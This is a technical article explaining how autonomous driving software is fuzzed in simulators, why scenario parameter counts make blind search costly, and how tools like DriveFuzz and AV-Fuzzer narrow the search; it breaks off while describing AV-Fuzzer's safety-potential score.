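# Fuzzing autonomous driving software in simulation, and the problem of too many scenario parameters

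## How driving software is fuzzed in a simulator

A fuzzer is a program that tests other software by generating large numbers of inputs, running the software on each, and recording the ones that make it fail. Programmers use fuzzing mostly to find crashes and security holes in file readers, network services and operating systems. Researchers also fuzz driving software, the full stack of programs that drives a car, from sensing to control. Here, each input is a traffic situation. The fuzzer stages the situation in a simulator, lets the software drive through it, and keeps varying the most promising situations until the simulated car hits something or breaks a traffic rule.

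Testers use a simulator because dangerous situations are rare on real roads. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2021) note in *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* that even millions of miles of road testing seldom trigger them. In simulation, a pedestrian can step out in front of the car as often as the tester likes, at no risk to anyone. Rong, Shin and colleagues (2020) add in *LGSVL Simulator* that a simulator can reproduce a problematic situation exactly, which lets developers check whether a fix works.

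### The software under test

Driving software usually consists of four layers, each using the output of the one before. The sensing layer collects camera images, radar returns, GPS positions, accelerations, and the 3D points that a LiDAR (a laser scanner) measures around the car. The perception layer uses this data to work out where the car is and what surrounds it. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), it typically finds the car's position by matching LiDAR points against a detailed stored map, and uses neural networks to detect lanes, traffic lights and other road users. The planning layer predicts where those road users are heading and chooses a route, a manoeuvre such as a lane change, and an exact path with speeds. The actuation layer, which some authors call control, turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

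The commands move the car, the sensors register its new position, and the cycle repeats. Errors pass through this loop along with the data. *DriveFuzz* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) describes a small error in the measured distance to an object that does no visible harm in the perception layer but causes errors when the planner computes a path. A test of perception alone would probably miss it, which is the main argument for fuzzing the whole stack at once.

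The usual targets are the open-source systems Apollo, which the Chinese company Baidu has developed since 2017, and Autoware, which began at Nagoya University in 2015. Apollo's modules exchange messages through a framework called CyberRT, while Autoware's use the Robot Operating System (ROS), which is common in robotics.

Some driving software has no such layers. An end-to-end driver uses one neural network to map sensor data directly to control commands, merging perception, planning and control. Testers therefore lose most of the intermediate results they could otherwise inspect. For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) had only five practitioners, all at one long-established car maker, rate twelve open questions about testing. Two questions shared the top score of 4.4 out of 5: how the move to end-to-end designs changes testing, and how anyone could argue that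 the testing of such a driver is complete. Song and colleagues then found sixteen methods for testing end-to-end drivers, all of which generate dangerous scenarios. A fuzzer that only sets up the traffic and monitors how the car moves can work on either design, because it needs no access to the software's internals.

### The simulator

Driving simulators run on video-game engines. CARLA uses Unreal Engine, and LG Electronics' LGSVL (also known as SVL) uses Unity. The simulator computes the car's surroundings, the data each sensor would produce, and the car's physical response to steering and braking. A communication bridge sends images, LiDAR points and GPS readings to the driving software and returns its steering, throttle and brake commands. The simulated car that the software controls is called the ego vehicle, and any other simulated road user, such as a car or pedestrian, is called an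 actor.

Kim and colleagues describe how the driving software and the CARLA simulator exchange data in each frame. The simulator applies the latest commands to the ego vehicle and moves the other actors, such as a pedestrian walking north at 1.5 metres a second. The driving software then reads the new sensor data and works out its next command. Heavy rendering can make simulated time run slower than real time, so Kim and colleagues synchronise the software's clock with the simulator's. Otherwise, the software could run short of sensor data for reasons unrelated to how well it drives.

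The bridge also lets a tester skip a layer. LGSVL can send the planner exact outlines of nearby objects instead of camera images, which assumes perfect perception. Simpler simulators such as CommonRoad supply exact positions by default and also simplify the vehicle physics. In the *SimFusion* experiments (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), these simpler simulators ran a test 1.8 to 4 times faster than detailed ones but missed many failures that the detailed ones exposed.

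LG suspended active development of LGSVL in January 2022, according to minutes of the Autoware Foundation (2022), although the source code remains available. Fuzzers that depend on LGSVL therefore run on a simulator its maker no longer maintains. CARLA is still being developed. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) announced support for NVIDIA rendering models that can change the buildings, vehicles or weather in the simulator's output in response to a text prompt.

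### What a scenario contains

A scenario is one complete test input. It specifies the map, the route, the actors and their movements, the road surface and the weather. Traffic researchers use "scene" for a snapshot and "scenario" for a description of how one scene develops into the next over time.

Many authors sort a scenario's contents with a five-layer model, which is unrelated to the four layers of the software. Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer (2017) derived it from an earlier four-layer version by separating the road from its signs and markings, in *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles*. The table shows their example, a simple motorway scene, beside the settings that ScenarioFuzz can alter. ScenarioFuzz is a recent fuzzer for CARLA, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) present in *Dance of the ADS*.

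| Layer | Example from Bagschik and colleagues | What the fuzzer of Wang and colleagues can alter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road | Two lanes and a hard shoulder | Nothing; it selects a place on an existing map |
| 2. Signs, lights, markings, barriers | Solid edge lines, a dashed line between the lanes, crash barriers | Nothing, for the same reason |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | None | Puddles: number, position, size and friction |
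| 4. Objects | A blue car begins to change lanes behind a yellow car | Vehicles and pedestrians: number, type, path and speed |
| 5. Weather and light | Normal weather | Cloud, rain, standing water, wind, fog, wetness, and two angles for the sun |

Later versions add a sixth layer for digital information such as radio messages between vehicles. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) compares the layers to a board game. The first three layers form the board, the actors move on it, and the weather affects both. Rain, for instance, belongs to the fifth layer but changes the friction of the lanes in the first.

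The layers describe only the surroundings, and a test also needs a task for the ego vehicle. Hu and colleagues print a sample input file that contains both. Its fixed part specifies a map of San Francisco, a bounded driving area, and a start and end point for a Lincoln sedan driven by Apollo. The part that the fuzzer may change lists another sedan and an SUV with their positions, a green traffic light, and sunny weather at nine in the morning.

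Even a coarse description of traffic allows many different scenes. Bagschik and colleagues' program generated 1,016 of them from three vehicles on a three-lane motorway in good weather, with a few fixed positions per lane and a short list of manoeuvres. They did not count variations in exact speed or distance.

### The fuzzing loop

An ordinary fuzzer starts from a few valid inputs, called seeds. For a program that reads PDF files, these might be some small PDFs. The fuzzer copies a seed and makes a change, called a mutation, such as flipping bits, adding to a number or replacing a value. It then runs the program on the altered file and checks for a crash. If the program crashed, the fuzzer saves the file for the developers. If not, it uses feedback, which is whatever it measured while the program ran, to decide whether to keep the file as a new seed or discard it. Then it picks another seed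 and repeats the process until someone stops it.

Hu and colleagues apply nearly every step of this loop to driving. The seed is a scenario, such as a drive across a junction with two other cars nearby. A mutation moves one of those cars, changes its speed or thickens the fog. Flipping random bits would produce nonsense, such as two cars in the same spot, so the fuzzer has to take into account what each value represents when changing it. Executing the input means simulating one scenario from start to finish, which is called a run. The fuzzer checks for collisions or traffic violations instead of program crashes, and its feedback comes from how the car drove.

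Feedback is hard to carry over from ordinary fuzzing to driving software. Most modern fuzzers for ordinary programs use code coverage, a record of which parts of the program the tests have executed, which they collect through small markers inserted into the program before testing starts. Suppose a PDF reader has a routine for embedded fonts that none of the seed files reaches. The first mutated file that reaches it causes no crash, but the fuzzer keeps the file because it has executed new code. Further mutations of that file are much more likely to get deep into the font routine than mutations of the original seeds, and the fuzzer needs no information about fonts. Driving software, however, runs much the same code whatever the traffic does, so code coverage is a poor guide to which tests to keep. Many driving fuzzers instead measure the car's behaviour, for example its smallest distance to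 any other road user during the run.

### Genetic algorithms

Because such a measurement is a number, a fuzzer can use it to rank scenarios as well as to keep or discard them. Many driving fuzzers do this with a genetic algorithm, which treats scenarios like a population of animals under selective breeding. Genetic algorithms are metaheuristics, general search methods that need only a score for each candidate and no model of the software under test.

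Sorokin and colleagues use a scenario small enough to follow by hand. The ego vehicle drives down a straight road, a pedestrian crosses in front of it, and the fuzzer controls three parameters: the car's target speed, the distance at which the pedestrian sets off, and the pedestrian's walking speed. Suppose the first population has four scenarios, with these invented results:

| Scenario | Car's speed | Pedestrian sets off when the car is | Walking speed | Smallest distance in the run |
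|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 km/h | 40 m away | 1.0 m/s | 14 m |
| B | 50 km/h | 30 m away | 1.5 m/s | 7 m |
| C | 40 km/h | 20 m away | 1.0 m/s | 5 m |
| D | 60 km/h | 50 m away | 2.0 m/s | 16 m |

The last column gives each scenario's fitness, the score that guides the search. Here, a smaller distance means a fitter scenario. Selection picks the parents. In a tournament, the algorithm draws scenarios at random and picks the fitter one, so B might beat A and C might beat D. Crossover then combines the parents' parameters. A child could take both speeds from B and the 20-metre distance from C. Mutation slightly changes one of the child's values, for example by raising the walking speed from 1.5 to 1.7 metres a second. The fuzzer runs the child, and this time the car comes within 0.7 metres of the pedestrian before it stops. Finally, in the survival step, the algorithm drops the least fit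 scenario, D, and breeds again from the rest.

Neither parent scenario was especially dangerous. The car was faster in B but had more warning, while in C it was slower and had little warning. Crossover combined the higher speed with the short warning, and combining hazards in this way can give it an advantage over changing one scenario at a time.

In their experiment, Sorokin and colleagues bred populations of twenty for three hours, starting from a sample spread evenly over the permitted ranges. Their algorithm scored each run on two measures, and its crossover can blend the parents' values, whereas the example only swaps them. A separate yes-or-no rule flagged a run as a failure if the car came within a metre of the pedestrian while still moving. The fitness has to be finer-grained than that rule, because if every safe run scored the same, the algorithm could not rank C above D.

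### Oracles and running time

When an ordinary program crashes, the operating system stops it and reports an error, which the fuzzer can use to detect the failure. But driving software can steer a car into a wall while every process in it runs normally, so a driving fuzzer needs an explicit oracle, a rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure. Kim and colleagues check every frame of the simulation against three oracles. The first flags any collision. The second flags speeding, leaving the lane or running a red light. The third flags a car that has stood still for more than 60 seconds without a legitimate reason such as a traffic light.

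Testers have to choose what these rules count as a failure. Crossing a yellow line is usually an offence, but it is sensible when a stopped vehicle blocks the lane. In one of their scenarios, Sorokin and colleagues count a failure as soon as the ego vehicle is within half a second of a collision, even if it doesn't then hit anything. Two fuzzers with different oracles can therefore report very different numbers of failures for the same driving.

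An oracle also cannot determine who was to blame. A failure, which is a run that the oracle flags, is not always caused by a fault, which is a defect in the software. For example, another driver may behave so recklessly that no software could have avoided the collision. Hu and colleagues' fuzzer therefore examines which parties collided and how they had been moving before it assigns responsibility.

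Security researchers are interested in these failures because an attacker may be able to cause one without hacking the vehicle. Kim and colleagues consider an attacker who controls only nearby objects or places, for example by driving another car alongside.

Fuzzing driving software is also much slower than ordinary fuzzing. A fuzzer for a file reader can run many inputs every second. DriveFuzz needed 150 seconds per run on average, and the simulation itself took up 94 percent of that time. At that rate, one simulator can run fewer than 300 scenarios in twelve hours. Simulation is still slow on newer hardware. With a fast graphics card, Sorokin and colleagues needed about 30 seconds for each run of the pedestrian scenario in CARLA, but more than five minutes on average for a motorway scenario in BeamNG.tech, another detailed simulator.

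## Why blind search fails when a scenario has many parameters

A blind search picks scenarios without looking at the results of earlier runs. It may step through a grid of preset values, draw values at random, or spread them evenly by a formula. In *Make Full Use of Testing Information*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute the low efficiency of such methods to ignoring what earlier runs reveal about the car. How much efficiency is lost depends on the dimension of the search, which is the number of parameters the fuzzer may change, and on how many of those parameters are relevant to the failure.

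### Counting the parameters

In Kim and colleagues' DriveFuzz, a scenario with two slippery puddles and three actors moving in straight lines has 33 parameters. Eight control the weather: rain, cloud, wind, fog, wetness, standing water and two angles for the sun. Each actor adds five, with two each for its starting position and destination on a flat map and one for its target speed. Each puddle adds four, with two for its position and one each for its size and friction. The last two are the start and end of the route, which are chosen from a list of waypoints on the map.

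That count is for a quiet street, and it is incomplete. An actor that follows a list of manoeuvres needs a parameter for each one. Some researchers describe a scenario by what each actor does at every time step. At ten decisions a second, ten seconds of traffic takes 100 parameters per actor. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), Zhang, Tao and colleagues reviewed 86 papers on the search for dangerous scenarios. They call the number of possible scenarios virtually infinite and list the explosion of the scenario space among the field's open problems.

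### What a week of simulation buys

Kim and colleagues ran four simulators side by side for a week, at an average of 150 seconds a run. At that rate, each simulator can complete 4,032 runs in a week, and the four together about 16,100. The table shows how many parameters a complete grid can cover with that many runs.

| Values tried per parameter | Parameters covered in a week | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
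| 2 | 13 | 8,192 |
| 3 | 8 | 6,561 |
| 5 | 6 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 4 | 10,000 |

Five values per parameter is coarse. If an actor may start anywhere along 50 metres of road, the five starting points lie about ten metres apart. Even so, testing every combination for just six parameters takes the whole week, and the quiet street has 33. Trying only two values for each of the 33 would require 2³³ runs, or 8.6 billion, which would take the four simulators more than 10,000 years.

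The mathematician Richard Bellman named this growth the curse of dimensionality. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, give its general form. Suppose a tester wants to estimate some quantity, such as the smallest distance to another car, to within an error ε for every scenario with d parameters. If the tester knows only that small changes in the parameters cause proportionately small changes in the quantity, this takes on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ runs on a grid.

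As a scenario gains parameters, each run covers a smaller share of the space. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling*, assume that the result of one test also holds for a small sphere of similar scenarios around it, and they measure coverage as the share of the space that the spheres fill. The calculation is simpler with boxes. If each run stands for all scenarios that differ from it by at most a tenth of the range in every parameter, its box covers a fifth of the space in one dimension and one part in 15,625 in six. In 33 dimensions, a week of runs covers at most about one part in seven billion billion. Ge and colleagues remark that nobody has yet claimed a method good enough to cover an entire high-dimensional space.

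Adding simulators increases the number of runs only in proportion to the hardware. *Drivora* (2026) describes a testing infrastructure that connects to twelve driving systems and can run many scenarios in parallel to make full use of the available machines. But a seventh parameter with five values multiplies the grid by five, so finishing in the same week takes twenty simulators instead of four. Shortening each run also increases the number of runs only in proportion. If each run took 30 seconds instead of 150, four simulators would complete 80,640 runs a week, just enough for seven parameters (78,125 runs) and far too few for eight.

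### The odds for random sampling

However, a tester can find failures without covering the whole space. Suppose a failure occurs whenever each of k particular parameters falls within a certain fraction f of its range. For instance, the car might hit a pedestrian only if the pedestrian's speed, the car's speed and the distance between them each lie within a certain tenth of the range the fuzzer allows. Then k is 3 and f is 1/10.

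If the fuzzer draws every parameter independently and evenly over its range, each has a chance f of being right. These chances multiply, so one run gets all k parameters right with probability fᵏ, and the first failure takes 1/fᵏ runs on average. The chance of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − fᵏ)ⁿ. The next table applies both formulas to windows a tenth of the range wide, with four simulators at 150 seconds a run.

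| Parameters that must be right (k) | Expected runs | Expected time | Chance of success within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 minutes | almost certain |
| 2 | 100 | 1 hour | almost certain |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10 hours | almost certain |
| 4 | 10,000 | 4 days | 80% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 6 weeks | 15% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 14 months | 2% |

These formulas do not include the dimension d, because a parameter that has no influence on the failure is "right" whatever its value and so multiplies the probability by one. Whether blind search is practical therefore depends far more on k than on d. For example, random sampling finds a two-parameter failure after 100 runs on average, whether the scenario has two parameters or 33.

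The calculation assumes that the other parameters don't affect whether the failure occurs, but in traffic they often do. A third car may block the pedestrian's way, or thick fog may make the software drive so slowly that it stops in time. A parameter that can prevent the failure belongs among the k, even if most of its values don't prevent it. Real danger zones also aren't necessarily boxes, although Wu and colleagues approximate them as boxes to measure their size.

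### Effective dimension

Other fields call k the effective dimension. A function of many variables has a low effective dimension if only a few of them noticeably change its value. In the simplest case, f(x, y) is nearly equal to some function of x alone. For driving tests, the effective dimension of a failure is the number of parameters that decide whether it occurs.

In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) used the idea to explain why random search can match or beat grid search with far fewer trials. Before training a neural network, engineers have to choose settings such as the learning rate and the number of artificial neurons. Each trial means training a network, which is slow, like running a driving test. Many engineers searched for good settings on a grid, but Bergstra and Bengio picked them at random. With seven settings to choose, eight random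 trials matched or beat earlier grid searches that had averaged 100 trials.

Their explanation uses an example of nine trials with two settings, only one of which matters. A three-by-three grid tests only three values of the important setting, each three times, while nine random trials test nine different values. Each additional irrelevant setting makes the grid more wasteful, because the grid repeats every combination of the other settings for each value of the new one.

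A grid over driving parameters wastes runs in the same way. Suppose only two of the six parameters in the 15,625-run grid matter. The grid contains only 25 different combinations of those two, and it runs each one 625 times. Suppose also that the failure occurs only when both parameters fall within certain windows, each a tenth of the parameter's range wide. If the grid values sit at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the range, such a window falls between two of them nearly half the time. When that happens in either parameter, all 15,625 runs miss the failure, whereas random sampling would have needed about 100 runs to find it.

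To check that the effective dimension was low, Bergstra and Bengio fitted a statistical model that estimates how strongly each setting affects the result. Between one and four of the seven settings mattered, depending on the data set. The learning rate always mattered, but the other important settings varied, so an engineer could not have known in advance which ones to include in a small grid. Testers of driving software face the same difficulty, since one fault may depend on where a car is parked and another on how slippery the road is.

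Spreading the trials more carefully made little difference. In a simulation, Bergstra and Bengio hid a target that filled one percent of a space with three or five dimensions, and counted how often each method found it in up to 512 trials. Some grids did best when the target was a cube, but every grid did worse than the other methods when the target was long and thin, so that only some dimensions mattered. Latin hypercube sampling, the even spread with which Sorokin and colleagues start their genetic algorithm, did no better than random draws. The Sobol sequence, which also spreads trials evenly, found the target a few percentage points more often.

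When Bergstra and Bengio added choices about how to prepare the data, random search needed 32 trials instead of 8 to beat the grid reliably, because many of the new choices hurt performance. With 64 or more trials, it found better networks than the search without those choices had. Similarly, a fuzzer that adds weather or puddles to its scenarios can reach failures it couldn't reach before, but the failures it could already reach become a smaller share of the scenarios.

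### What irrelevant parameters cost a guided search

Irrelevant parameters slow down a fuzzer that improves scenarios by small mutations, though they don't affect random sampling. If only k of the d parameters are relevant and the fuzzer changes one at random each time, an average of k in every d mutations change a relevant one. With two relevant parameters out of 33, that is 6 percent. The other 94 percent of runs change parameters such as the angle of the sun, which have no effect on the near miss.

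Genetic algorithms have the same problem in a milder form. Sorokin and colleagues mutate each parameter with a probability of about 1/d, where d is the number of parameters, so each new scenario has one change on average. The probability is 0.33 for three parameters, 0.25 for four and 0.09 for the ten or eleven in their motorway scenario. If two parameters matter, a mutation step changes at least one of them 56 percent of the time with three parameters and 17 percent of the time with eleven. Raising the rate would change the relevant parameters more often, but it would also disturb those that already had the right value.

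An idealised calculation shows when guidance is still worth having. Suppose the feedback is perfect: the fuzzer notices whenever a relevant parameter enters its window, and keeps it there. It starts with none of them right, and each mutation redraws one random parameter from its whole range. When r relevant parameters are still wrong, a mutation succeeds with probability f × r/d. The expected total is the sum of d/(f × r) for r from 1 to k. With windows a tenth of the range wide, this gives:

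| Parameters that must be right (k) | Random sampling | Perfect guidance, no irrelevant parameters | Perfect guidance, 33 parameters in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 330 |
| 2 | 100 | 30 | 495 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 55 | 605 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 83 | 688 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 147 | 809 |

With 33 parameters, random sampling beats guided search on failures that depend on one or two of them, but does much worse on failures that depend on four or more. Real fuzzers have far less perfect feedback than this sketch assumes, but they can also combine good scenarios or concentrate on parameters that are more likely to matter. Still, the table suggests that even an effective guided fuzzer will show little advantage on simple faults.

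Irrelevant parameters also make it harder to train surrogate models, which learn from past runs to predict the result of a new one without simulating it. Learning that the sun's angle has no effect takes many runs, and can take on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ when nothing else is known. Sorokin and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by predicting whether a low-fidelity and a high-fidelity simulator will agree on the verdict, which is simpler than predicting the driving itself.

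### How many parameters real failures depend on

Kim and colleagues offer some evidence on the effective dimension of real faults, although their aim was to learn how easily an attacker could trigger them. DriveFuzz had found the faults in Autoware and in Behavior Agent, a simpler driving program that comes with the CARLA simulator. An attacker could trigger eleven of the 30 with an object, a pedestrian or another vehicle. For each of the eleven, Kim and colleagues varied the object's colour, shape, location and trajectory, and the weather, and noted which of these had to be right to trigger the fault.

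| What the software does wrong | Faults | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks small objects on the road | 1 | Location close to the car's path, and height below 50 cm |
| Fails to stop for something that cuts in from the side | 2 | Trajectory: ends less than 1 m from the car |
| Makes no attempt to avoid a vehicle coming from behind or from the side | 4 | Trajectory: approaches from that direction |
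| Clips a stationary obstacle while turning | 1 | Location: within a window of 66 cm |
| Stops for good because of a vehicle standing on the pavement | 1 | Location: on the pavement |
| Changes lanes into another car | 1 | Trajectory: drives alongside at a similar speed |
| Ignores traffic in other lanes at a junction | 1 | Location: on the crossing lane |

Ten of the eleven faults depended on a single attribute, and the eleventh depended on two. Weather and colour never mattered. The other 19 faults depended on where the car drove. One needed a slope steeper than 30 degrees that flattens abruptly at the bottom, another needed a sharp right-hand bend, and two needed a slippery puddle where the car turns. Only two of the 19 needed one specific spot on the map.

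These results fit the idea of low effective dimension, but one attribute can include several parameters. A location takes two numbers, so a trajectory, which combines a starting point, a destination and a speed, can have as many as five parameters. Their windows may be wide, though, since a vehicle can approach from behind in many ways, for example. Kim and colleagues also started from scenarios that already failed, so the road and the rest of the traffic were already suitable.

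The list also reflects a selection effect. With only about 16,000 runs, the fuzzer could hardly have found a fault that needs six parameters in narrow windows, even if the software contained many such faults. The list shows that faults with few conditions exist and are dangerous, but not how common faults with many conditions are.

### A window of 66 centimetres

The obstacle fault is an example of these odds. Autoware measures the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the car, as if the car were a point, and its planner does not allow for the car's width. This does no harm on a straight road, but when the car turns past an obstacle that partly blocks the junction, the corner of its bumper can hit the obstacle. Kim and colleagues moved the obstacle back and forth and found that the collision occurs when it is between 14.60 and 15.26 metres from the car's starting position, a range of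 66 centimetres.

How long random sampling would take to put an obstacle there depends on the area in which the fuzzer places actors, which Kim and colleagues describe only as configurable. If that area covers 50 metres of road and the obstacle's sideways position is already right, the 0.66-metre window is 1.3 percent of the range. Random sampling would then need about 76 runs on average (50/0.66), which would take four simulators some 47 minutes. The average would be 30 runs for a 20-metre stretch and 152 for a 100-metre stretch.

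If the sideways position also varies, over another 50 metres, and must also fall within 66 centimetres, the expected number of runs is 76 squared, or about 5,700, which take two and a half days. The route may add a further condition. Kim and colleagues used 40 starting routes, eight of them at ordinary junctions. If the fuzzer picked routes at random and only those eight could produce the collision, the expected number would rise fivefold, to about 28,700 runs. With these three ordinary conditions, blind search would take about twelve days to find a fault with one critical attribute.

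A grid does worse. It needs 76 positions along the 50 metres to be sure of hitting the window. A tester who doesn't know which parameter needs steps this fine has to use them for every parameter. With only three parameters, that comes to 76³ runs, or about 439,000, which would take the four simulators half a year.

### Rare failures

Dangerous events are also rare, which is a separate problem from the number of parameters. Liu and Feng (2024) point out in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that these events are so improbable that most of the available data contain very little information about them. An automated car as safe as a human driver would cover about 100 million miles on real roads for each fatal accident. The problem gets worse as the software improves, because safer driving produces fewer dangerous events to learn from.

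Liu and Feng apply the argument to neural networks, which learn by averaging many small corrections, one from each piece of training data. Suppose only a proportion ρ of the data is critical and the rest adds noise that averages to zero. Under a further assumption about how evenly the noise is spread, they prove that the variance of the averaged correction is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if only the critical events contributed. If one event in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times larger, and the noise hides the useful signal.

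A fuzzer can choose dangerous traffic, so it does not have to wait for 100 million miles of driving. But the point about information still applies. Liu and Feng stress that the critical data should include near misses as well as crashes, and driving fuzzers score a run by the smallest distance between the car and another object for the same reason.

Rare events and large numbers of variables are also hard to handle together, because methods that address one problem are weakened by the other. In importance sampling, a standard method for rare events, the tester draws dangerous situations more often than they occur in traffic, then gives each result less weight to correct for this. The variance of the corrected result can grow exponentially with the number of variables. According to Liu and Feng, this is why most such methods handle only short scenes with a few other road users. Deep learning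 copes well with many variables, but it has too little to learn from when events are rare.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) faced this problem when estimating crash rates in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*. They wanted to combine ten ways of sampling dangerous traffic, any of which could apply at each time step. For ten seconds of driving at ten steps a second, the standard calculation would have involved 10¹⁰² combinations. They made it manageable by considering only the critical variables, such as what the most important other vehicle does in the few moments when a crash is possible. In simulated overtaking scenarios, this made the evaluation about ten times faster than the previous method. Like random search, it works because most of the variables hardly affect the outcome.

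### Impossible scenarios and long routes

Many random combinations of parameters describe situations that cannot exist, such as a pedestrian inside a wall. Kim and colleagues require the actors to start at least a few metres apart and clear of buildings. They also cap actors' speeds, for example at 20 miles an hour for vehicles. When a random position breaks the rules, the fuzzer draws another. It needed 300 retries on average to get a valid scenario, and 2,000 in an extreme case.

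Rejecting invalid scenarios takes little time because the fuzzer checks the positions before it starts the simulator. Without the check, 300 invalid scenarios at 150 seconds each would occupy a simulator for 12.5 hours before the first useful run. The problem grows with traffic because every pair of actors has to be compatible, and the number of pairs rises from three with three actors to 45 with ten.

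Long routes take more time to test because the simulator has to play out the whole drive. Kim and colleagues found that the time per run varied greatly with the length of the scenario. A run ends as soon as a failure occurs, so safe runs take longer. At five minutes a run, the number of runs possible in the week falls to about 8,000. A longer route also gives the actors more possible positions and more moments at which to act, so the fuzzer has to search a larger space with fewer runs.

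### Reducing the parameters by statistics

One response is to describe the same traffic with fewer numbers, which is possible because parameters are often correlated. When a car brakes, its speed at one moment largely determines its speed a tenth of a second later, so fifty recorded speeds contain much less than fifty independent pieces of information.

In *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric*, de Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022) exploit this with singular value decomposition. They start from recorded traffic scenes of one type, such as cars cutting in. They write each scene as a column of numbers containing the speeds and positions at many moments and fixed values such as the duration. They weight the numbers, subtract the average scene, and put the columns side by side in a matrix X. The decomposition X = UΣVᵀ then breaks the scenes down into basic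 patterns, the columns of U. One pattern might be "brakes harder than average" and another "brakes later than average". Each scene is the average scene plus some amount of each pattern.

The matrix Σ contains a singular value σ for each pattern, in decreasing order, which measures how much the pattern contributes to the differences between the recorded scenes. The first m patterns account for a share of the total variation equal to

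(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_N²),

where N is the number of all patterns. A tester can keep adding patterns until the share passes a threshold such as 95 percent and drop the rest. The amounts of the remaining patterns are the new parameters, often only a handful. If the tester keeps too few, the scenes become oversimplified. If the tester keeps too many, the curse of dimensionality returns, because de Gelder and colleagues also estimate how likely each combination of values is in real traffic, and that takes more data with every parameter.

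The method keeps whatever varies most in the recordings, which may not be what causes a crash. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, warn that the criterion for choosing the number of parameters does not depend on the simulation's outcome. They tested how much this matters on scenes filmed by drones above German motorways: 362 cars cutting in, 819 cars pulling out to reveal a slower one ahead, and 482 cars braking hard. They simulated each scene ten times with different gaps between the vehicles, first as recorded and then in reduced form, and checked whether the verdict stayed the same. They used four simple mathematical models of a careful driver in place of driving software.

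For cars cutting in, four or five parameters generally reproduced the verdicts best. For braking, five did better than three or four. For cars pulling out, neither three nor five were enough for two of the driver models. The other two models were so sensitive to acceleration that, even with seven parameters, the small errors left by the reduction were enough to change the outcome. So the right number depends on the manoeuvre, the driver and what counts as a failure. De Gelder and Op den Camp expect detailed simulators to need more parameters, because rain, for example, can then affect the car too. Reducing the parameters also risks losing small differences that matter. At Autoware's junction, moving the obstacle by 66 centimetres determines whether the car crashes, but that shift would barely register as variation among recorded positions spread over 50 metres.

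Other proposals divide the parameter space instead of compressing it. *DiCriTest* (2025) cuts each parameter's range into intervals and searches the resulting boxes. Its two-parameter illustration has five intervals by four, which gives 20 boxes, and each further parameter multiplies that total by its own number of intervals. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) criticises an earlier method, which groups similar scenarios into clusters, for neglecting how parameters interact. It proposes checking every cell of a divided space, after reducing the number of dimensions to keep the calculation feasible.

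### Four ways out

A fuzzer can change four quantities in this calculation. One is the number of parameters it varies. Varying fewer helps grids, mutations and learned models, but the fuzzer may fix a parameter at a value that rules out the failure. For example, the controller in Behavior Agent accelerates too hard when the wheels slip, and a fuzzer that never places a puddle is unlikely to discover this.

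With better guidance, a fuzzer no longer has to get all the relevant parameters right in the same run. The idealised calculation gave 688 runs instead of 10,000 for four relevant parameters and perfect feedback.

Better seeds and mutations increase the fraction f. If knowledge of traffic lets the fuzzer halve the range of each of those four parameters without cutting off the dangerous part, the expected number of random runs falls from 10,000 to 625.

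Finally, the fuzzer can evaluate each scenario in less time, by using a faster simulator or by predicting which scenarios are not worth simulating. A fivefold speedup allows five times as many runs, which helps a lot if finding a failure takes 50,000 runs but hardly at all if it takes a billion.

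## Vary only the manoeuvres of a few cars, as AV-Fuzzer does

The simplest way to keep a search small is to hold most of the scenario constant. *AV-FUZZER* (Li et al., 2020) fixes the road, the weather and every vehicle's starting position, and varies only how two other cars drive. It uses a genetic algorithm, modified to search more closely around near misses and to restart when progress stops.

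### Twenty parameters

According to Kim and colleagues, who read its source code, AV-Fuzzer divides a scenario into five time slices. In each slice, each of the two cars gets a target speed and one of three manoeuvres: go straight, change to the left lane or change to the right lane. Two cars, five slices and two settings make 20 parameters. The target speed can be anything from 0 to 41 metres a second (148 km/h), and the car accelerates or brakes towards it as its simulated physics allow.

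With only ten possible speeds, each car would have 30 options per slice, and the whole scenario would have 30¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, combinations. Each run took Li and colleagues 3.6 minutes on average, so one simulator would take about four billion years to try them all. The space is smaller than it would be if everything in the scenario varied, but it still needs a guided search.

But the restriction makes guidance more effective, because every mutation changes how a nearby car drives. In the idealised calculation with perfect feedback, finding a failure that needs four parameters in narrow windows takes 417 runs when there are 20 parameters and 688 when there are 33. An early crash can depend on even fewer parameters, because a crash in the third time slice cannot depend on what the cars would have done in the fourth or fifth. Fixed starting positions also avoid the hundreds of retries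 that Kim and colleagues needed to place actors validly. When one scenario ends in a crash and a close variant doesn't, the developer knows that the movements of two cars caused the difference.

### Safety potential

Distance alone is a poor measure of danger, since a gap of seven metres is ample at walking pace and far too short on a motorway. Li and colleagues therefore score a moment of driving by its safety potential:

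δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the greatest distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop under the hardest comfortable braking. The fuzzer calculates δ separately along and across the road, and the car counts as safe while both values are positive.

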